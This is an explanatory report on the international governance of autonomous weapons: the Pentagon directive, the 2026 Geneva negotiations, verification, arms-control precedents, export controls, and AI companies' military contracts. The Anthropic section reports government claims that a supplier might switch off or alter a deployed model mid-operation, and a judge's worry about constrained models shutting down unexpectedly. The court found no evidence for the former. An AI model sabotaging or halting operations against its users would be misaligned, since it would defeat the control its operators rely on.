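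The United States restricts its autonomous weapons through a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, found this definition similar to the wording that the Geneva group provisionally accepted in 2024. The dispute between Washington and the treaty's supporters is therefore about which rules should apply to these weapons.

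Under the 2023 directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make the assessment it reserves to operators. The standard does not require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" can mean different things for a missile defence gun and a drone over a town. Except for the exempted defensive systems, senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

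The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon, including those that target people. It has restrained the American armed forces, since it requires senior people to sign off on a decision. But other states cannot rely on it, because it is an internal order that the Pentagon can rewrite without the approval of Congress or any foreign government. In June 2026 the White House allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended in September.

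### What changed before the September agreement

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its text on 4 September 2026, after spending 30 days on it in formal meetings over three years. The December 2025 draft contained prohibitions and, separately, measures that states "should" take. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and attacks on civilians.

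An anti-personnel drone that recognises soldiers reasonably well could pass all of these tests, because someone could lawfully use it where there are no civilians. The prohibitions would ban weapons that are bad at telling soldiers from civilians and forbid using accurate ones against civilians, but they would not limit how many accurate ones a state could build.

The draft came closest to the Red Cross position when it recommended that states keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and restrict them to "military objects". Read literally, this would have ruled out attacks on people, since soldiers are not objects. But the draft presented the measure as a way of ensuring human judgement and control, not as a prohibition, and a state could have ignored it without breaking any rule.

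Under one paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war. The chair, In den Bosch, removed it on 3 September, one day before the talks ended. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that replacing it with "should" risked weakening duties states already have, so he preferred to leave the matter to possible future negotiations.

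Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the paragraph's deletion but accepted the compromise. Armenia had wanted a passage on the risk that buyers would divert such weapons to others. The deleted paragraph covered only weapons that cannot be used lawfully, which leaves out the most worrying ones, so its loss matters less than it seems. But it was the only part of the draft that forbade states to make or hold any weapons, and a small group that wants a hundred thousand drones would have to get them from a state's stock.

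The chair made a less noticeable change to the duty to understand the weapon. In December, states were to ensure that commanders and operators understood what an autonomous weapon could do and what effects it would have. By September, states were to ensure only that these things *can be* understood, because In den Bosch said understanding is difficult to ensure. A good manual might satisfy the new version even if the officer who launches the weapon has not read it.

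The requirement for human control remained, but in a looser form. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When the chair presented the adopted text to the November conference's preparatory committee, he said it requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise it, and includes "relevant measures", which he did not list. The United Nations transcript of that session does not mention caps on targets, area or the number of attacks. It is unclear whether the adopted text keeps any of these caps, which the Group had drafted only as recommendations, without numbers.

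A paragraph on mission parameters also remained. In the December draft, it was meant to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during the attack. This is a sensible protection against a machine that departs from its orders, but it would not stop the people who give the orders from replacing a list of tanks with a list of civilians.

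Turkey joined the consensus on a narrow reading of the text. According to the United Nations transcript of the last formal session before adoption, its delegate said that "must" in the text referred only to duties that each state already had, and that the references to control and human judgement did not require constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use.

Keeping the word "lethal" was another concession to the states that make the weapons. SIPRI reports that in the 2025 talks China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it, while most states wanted to delete it. The adopted characterisation covers weapons that can attack "in a way that results in loss of life". This wording does little harm for anti-personnel drones, but it might allow arguments over whether the characterisation covers a weapon that its maker says is meant to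 injure or to destroy equipment.

Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", but it still thought the text solid enough to start negotiations. Campaigners agreed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as a sufficient foundation, though one that does not reflect all the progress the Group made. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, more than 70 states were ready to do so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

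### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members review the treaty every five years, and the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the Group's text. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

At the conference, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish the negotiations within one year. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The campaign's director told Newsweek that only about a dozen states were opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

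In the CCW one state can block a decision, so a dozen are more than enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last two days of the talks. By Thursday evening the main terms of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody in the room could explain, and during the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

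The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended with an agreement "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might create no legal obligations, the Guardian reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). About three hours earlier, the draft no longer promised a binding treaty but still contained a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both phrases were removed before the talks ended.

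The Group of Governmental Experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. If it meets as often as before, it will have about 20 days of meetings. The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference, while Russia continued to argue that existing law is enough. China had told the preparatory committee that it supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW, but by consensus and on terms acceptable to all, which leaves it room to support or block almost any proposal.

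Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Negotiators told the American broadcaster NPR that the agreement was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026).

The new mandate formally goes somewhat further than the 2023 one. The earlier mandate required the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and the new one requires it to write the instrument. But the Group already has the elements. It lacks a decision to make them binding, which the conference postponed to a later meeting where Russia and the United States will have the same veto.

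Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to look elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is the obvious place because it votes by majority. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both, but in November 2025 it and Russia voted against that year's resolution, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved by 156 votes to 5.

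UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can open negotiations on a treaty that would bind those who join. It did this for nuclear weapons in 2016, and the resulting ban took effect in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would be in roughly the same position at first.

### Could anyone check?

Nuclear arms treaties worked by counting large objects at sites such as missile silos and bomber bases, which satellites can see and inspectors can visit. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same model with different files on board, so an inspector can't learn how many drones choose their own targets by counting them. Reading the software would show only what was installed that day, and states are already resisting even that. Turkey's delegate said in September that nobody should read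 the Group's report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

Civilian drones make forbidden weapons even harder to count, because a state that has none might own many thousands of drones that its workshops could convert, as Ukraine's workshops do. A treaty could hardly ban camera drones, which farmers and film crews also use. At most it could forbid armies to convert them, and an army could convert them indoors, out of sight.

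Inspectors could more easily check compliance with a rule on weight or sensors, but such a rule would allow any number of heavy autonomous weapons. A state could use those weapons to perfect software that recognises vehicles, then adapt it to recognise people and install it in small drones when a war began.

Checks after an attack are more promising than checks on arsenals. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia concluded from a missing antenna and an unencrypted computer that no person had guided the drone that hit the petrol station. A state that wanted to hide autonomous attacks could leave an antenna attached and encrypt the computer, but it would have to do both on every drone, risking a mistake each time.

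Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed in 2013 that states be required to produce the evidence themselves. For each attack, an army would store a record of what the operator saw and ordered, and immediately send an international body a short code computed from that record. If somebody later complained about the attack, the army would have to hand over the record. If the record had been changed, it would no longer match the code.

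This would not stop an army from faking a record at the time of the attack, or from having a bored operator approve everything. It would also take a lot of work in a war with thousands of drone attacks a day. But it avoids the problem of secret software, because inspectors could verify that a person took part, which is the rule in dispute, without seeing how the weapon works.

### Poison gas, germs and mines

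Earlier weapons bans also had to deal with dual use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits all toxic chemicals, rather than a fixed list, unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and their types and quantities fit those purposes. A waterworks can therefore use chlorine legally, even though the treaty bans chlorine bombs. Inspectors based in The Hague check chemical plants and stockpiles, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

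Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chlorine and nerve gas against its own people. But most armies gave up their chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed it.

The test of purpose would work badly for autonomous weapons. Chlorine made for waterworks has a civilian customer, and a large unexplained stock is suspicious. An army with a million anti-personnel drones can say it needs them to fight another army, which is a permitted purpose, and that may well be true. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million piloted drones in one year to defend itself, so a large stock is weak evidence of a prohibited purpose.

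The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test of purpose but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, which had joined, secretly ran a germ weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Members negotiated for years over an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would not catch cheats. A treaty on autonomous weapons without verification would have the same weakness, and software is even easier to hide than a laboratory.

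In 1995, CCW members banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any had reached the battlefield, and armies have largely complied. It helped that armies could keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, and that they had not come to depend on the ones they gave up. Autonomous weapons that target people have already been used in Ukraine, so it may be too late to ban them as early.

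The closest precedent is the treaty on anti-personnel mines. It bans mines designed to be set off by a person, which kill whoever steps on them, but not anti-vehicle mines. The Red Cross wants to draw nearly the same line for autonomous weapons. The treaty also arose from a situation like the present one. In 1996 the CCW's members, who decide by consensus, could agree only on rules such as requiring some mines to self-destruct. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997.

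The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and some states outside the treaty stopped exporting them. This is the best evidence that a treaty on autonomous weapons could do some good without the great powers. It would probably do less, because most of the states that gave up mines had armies that could manage without them, and a drone that finds infantry is far more useful to an army than a mine.

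The mine treaty has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which was laying huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and their governments said they could no longer accept a restriction that Russia did not share.

Finland had destroyed more than a million anti-personnel mines to comply with the Ottawa Treaty, so when it decided to withdraw it had none to lay and had to arrange new production, which takes many months. A ban on possessing anti-personnel autonomous weapons could impose the same delay if it also covered the training data and software. If members could keep those and their piloted drones, a state that withdrew might need only a software update to rearm.

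Ukraine, which joined the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2005, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war is over. The drafters foresaw that governments would want to leave when the ban mattered most, but they gave no one the power to enforce the limit on withdrawal.

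## Can suppliers and exporters withhold the dangerous uses?

A government that rejects a ban still needs suppliers for its weapons or their parts. Those suppliers could refuse to sell for the most dangerous uses, and other governments could forbid their companies to export. Both methods work only if the seller can tell a dangerous sale from a harmless one.

It is hard to withhold the dangerous uses of small drones. A drone that surveys crops needs motors, a battery, a camera, a satellite receiver and often a small computer whose software counts plants or finds diseased ones. A drone that hunts soldiers needs the same parts, plus an explosive and software trained on different images. The company that sells the motors does not learn how they will be used, and there are too many motors to track. The 4.5 million small drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025 would need 18 million, at four each.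 Recognition software is even harder to control, because anyone can download a detector that finds people, and the download does not pass through customs.

### Export controls on drones

The oldest controls, on missiles, come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement that seven governments announced in 1987 and 35 now follow. Its members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly what an early nuclear warhead required. Each government decides case by case whether to export drones that have the range but carry less.

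The MTCR's weight limit restricts the heaviest weapons, while the one Russell suggested for autonomous weapons would ban the lightest. Half a tonne of explosive would fill more than 166,000 of Russell's hypothetical three-gram charges, and a drone carrying one charge would not come near either threshold. The regime also covers drones that can fly out of sight and spray from a tank of more than 20 litres, because they could spread a chemical or biological agent. A large crop-spraying drone may therefore need a licence when a quadcopter that can carry a grenade does not.

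The United States has loosened the MTCR's limits for its own exports by reinterpreting them. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category, regardless of payload. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began to review exports of large drones such as the Reaper the way it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. American makers had been losing sales to China, which is not an MTCR member. These changes affect large, remotely piloted drones and make almost no difference to small ones, which the regime never covered.

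The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 members, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members agree on lists of controlled goods, but each decides for itself whether to license an export. Drones designed for military use are on the arms list whatever their size, so a company needs a licence to export a Switchblade. Civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight are on the dual-use list if they can stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also cope with gusts of about 46 kilometres an hour. Many attack drones fly for only about 20 minutes, which is below both limits. The group works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes to the lists. Since the invasion of Ukraine, several Western governments have therefore adopted new controls on their own.

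China belongs to neither group, although it makes most of the world's civilian drones. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for certain drones, engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment, and prohibited the export of any civilian drone for military use. A year later it lifted temporary controls on some consumer drones and added more sensors to the list.

| Controls | What they cover | What escapes |
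|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Drones with a range of 300 km, most strictly those that carry 500 kg, and large sprayers | Nearly all small drones |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Military drones of any size, long-flying civilian drones, some sensors | Short-flying civilian drones, ordinary cameras, motors and small computers |
| China's rules | Listed drones and parts, and any civilian drone the exporter knows is for military use | Unlisted parts, and sales where the buyer hides the purpose |

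A workshop that buys civilian parts and assembles the weapon at home avoids most of these controls, because no finished weapon crosses a border.

### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned most exports to Russia of chips that could be used in weapons. That August, the think tank RUSI reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies, in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. Many of those parts had probably reached Russia before the ban, but later evidence casts more doubt on the ban. President Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched on one night in October 2025 contained 102,785 foreign parts, or about 187 each. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such figures, and a cheap converter counts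 as much as a processor in the total.

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for targets by itself. Its Chinese-made computer used a processor module from the American company Nvidia, which had stopped selling to Russia in 2022. Manufacturers often sell legally to distributors, who sell to other distributors, and the last one ships to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russian imports of the goods most useful for weapons were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the invasion. Export controls probably made these goods more expensive, which matters less to a state at war than to a small armed group.

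A manufacturer's own refusal to sell did little better. In April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine to keep its drones out of combat. Both armies kept buying them through other countries and flying them in large numbers.

Controls work better when one country dominates the supply of a part and the buyer obeys the law. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone until it could find other suppliers. But China did this to punish a company for dealing with Taiwan, and nothing suggests it would use the same power to prevent massacres.

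### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers of large AI models can be more selective than motor makers, because they sell directly to armed forces under contract. Some also run the models on their own computers, so they can see how customers use them. The Pentagon uses these models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, which is closer to decision support than to steering a drone.

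Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has always ruled out two military uses: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon accepted the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

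In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and let the Pentagon and its contractors use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon and Anthropic exchanged drafts for about three months. According to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage limits.

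On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic pointed out that, by making both threats, the Pentagon was treating the company as a danger to national security and its product as essential.

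Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also argued that such weapons cannot exercise the judgement of trained troops and need guardrails that do not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

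On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract.

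Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the designation did not meet the definition in the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a model after delivery, and argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

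In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law, citing the active military conflict. It upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making important operations fail. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that a company does not become a supply chain risk by openly enforcing limits on its product.

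Both rulings are in effect, since they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its procurement under the second law, but the wider ban on federal agencies and the order to contractors remain blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision was known at the start of December.

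### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons among the company's red lines. The contract itself allows all lawful purposes and rules out independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons after senior review, so the contract could allow uses that the red line forbids. OpenAI says the contract locks in the policies in force when it was signed, which protects against later loosening but not against uses those policies already allowed.

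OpenAI relies more on controlling where its models run. It keeps them in data centres under its own safety software and does not supply versions that could run inside a weapon, so a drone that has lost its radio link could not use them. This is a better restraint than a promise, because the Pentagon could not get around it without a version of the models that it does not have. It does less to restrain weapons that keep a data link, or software that proposes targets to people.

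Google has changed its position the most. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against its work on Project Maven, and it let the contract lapse. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google then pledged not to pursue weapons or any other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, citing a global competition for AI leadership. The old wording might not have prevented much, since injuring people is not the main purpose of a general-purpose model. The Geneva experts considered and rejected a similar test for autonomous weapons.

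In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that more than 580 employees had urged the company to refuse, arguing that it could not monitor what happened on those networks. The article also reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources.

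| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on autonomous weapons | No use for lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Who controls the safety settings | Anthropic before delivery, and it has no access afterwards | OpenAI, which runs the models | Google, which must adjust them if the government asks |
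| Outcome | Excluded from Pentagon procurement, under appeal | Agreement in February 2026 | Agreement in April 2026 |

Google's contract also gives it no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The company still says that AI should not control weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it has left the Pentagon to judge what is appropriate.

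### Who should decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His rhetoric was heated, but the argument behind it is serious. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. A company that refuses to help with autonomous weapons this year could next year refuse something a democracy needs for its defence, and voters would have no say in either decision. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, adds that an armed force cannot plan properly if the supplier of critical software keeps control over its lawful uses.

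However, Thayer accepts that a company may decline a sale, and declining is not a veto. A contractual limit is an ordinary term that the buyer can reject before any operation begins. The reported requirement to call Anthropic in real time is harder to defend, because an officer should not have to wait for a supplier's answer during an attack.

"All lawful uses" also restricts less than it seems to, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such and American policy allows them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. The Pentagon still refused Anthropic's limit, and its 2027 budget request included $54.6 billion for an autonomous warfare group.

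A company can argue from reliability without judging how a war should be fought, just as the engineer in Simpson and Müller's bridge example can set a weight limit without a view about the lorries. The Pentagon can test a model in the conditions it cares about, and it evaluates each version of Claude before using it. But the developer knows about failures that the Pentagon may not think to test for.

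The appeals judges used the same premise against Anthropic. At the May hearing, Katsas said there was a concern "that the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a black box, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model too unpredictable to trust with planning is certainly too unpredictable to trust with firing weapons. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models, which makes unpredictability a poor reason to exclude one company.

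However, a supplier who objects only to errors would have no reason to refuse once the models are reliable enough. A perfectly reliable autonomous weapon would still attack civilians on a target list as dependably as it would attack tanks. Amodei's other objection, that the weapon lacks a trained soldier's judgement, addresses this problem better, because a soldier may refuse to attack the civilians.

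### When another supplier agrees

Google's refusal in 2018 did not stop Project Maven. Palantir took over the work, and American forces were using Maven in Iran in 2026. The Pentagon has since reduced the effect that any one supplier's refusal would have. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told reporters that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. Elon Musk's company xAI has also signed a classified agreement.

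Suppose four companies could each supply what an army wants, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all four will refuse only 41% of the time. With ten companies, the figure is 11%. Real companies watch each other, which can raise or lower the odds that they all refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation. But Anthropic put its possible losses for 2026 at billions of dollars, which gives competitors a reason to sign. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

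Downloadable models further weaken suppliers' refusals, because anyone can get them without asking. Three weeks before its classified deal, Google released its Gemma 4 models under a licence that places no limits on military use. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models on the same terms, the smaller of which runs on a good laptop. These models are less capable than the ones the companies keep in their data centres, but recognising a person takes far less capability than they have. A government may need one of the few leading developers for an AI system that plans a campaign, but it can make a drone find people with a public detector and suitable images.

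A refusal can still delay a buyer. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and in April it was still using Anthropic's models, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported. A delay of months matters if a government wants a weapon for a war already under way. Refusals cause the longest delays when the supplier has something others lack, such as a store of combat footage or a factory that makes the finished weapon. Makers of general-purpose models are losing that advantage as their competitors catch up.

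A law could bind every American supplier and the Pentagon, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for refusing first. As of April 2026, Congress had not passed such a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" to ensure that the person approving an AI weapon's attack has at least a few seconds to think. The officers who checked Lavender's targets in Gaza reportedly took about 20 seconds per target, which is longer than that minimum.
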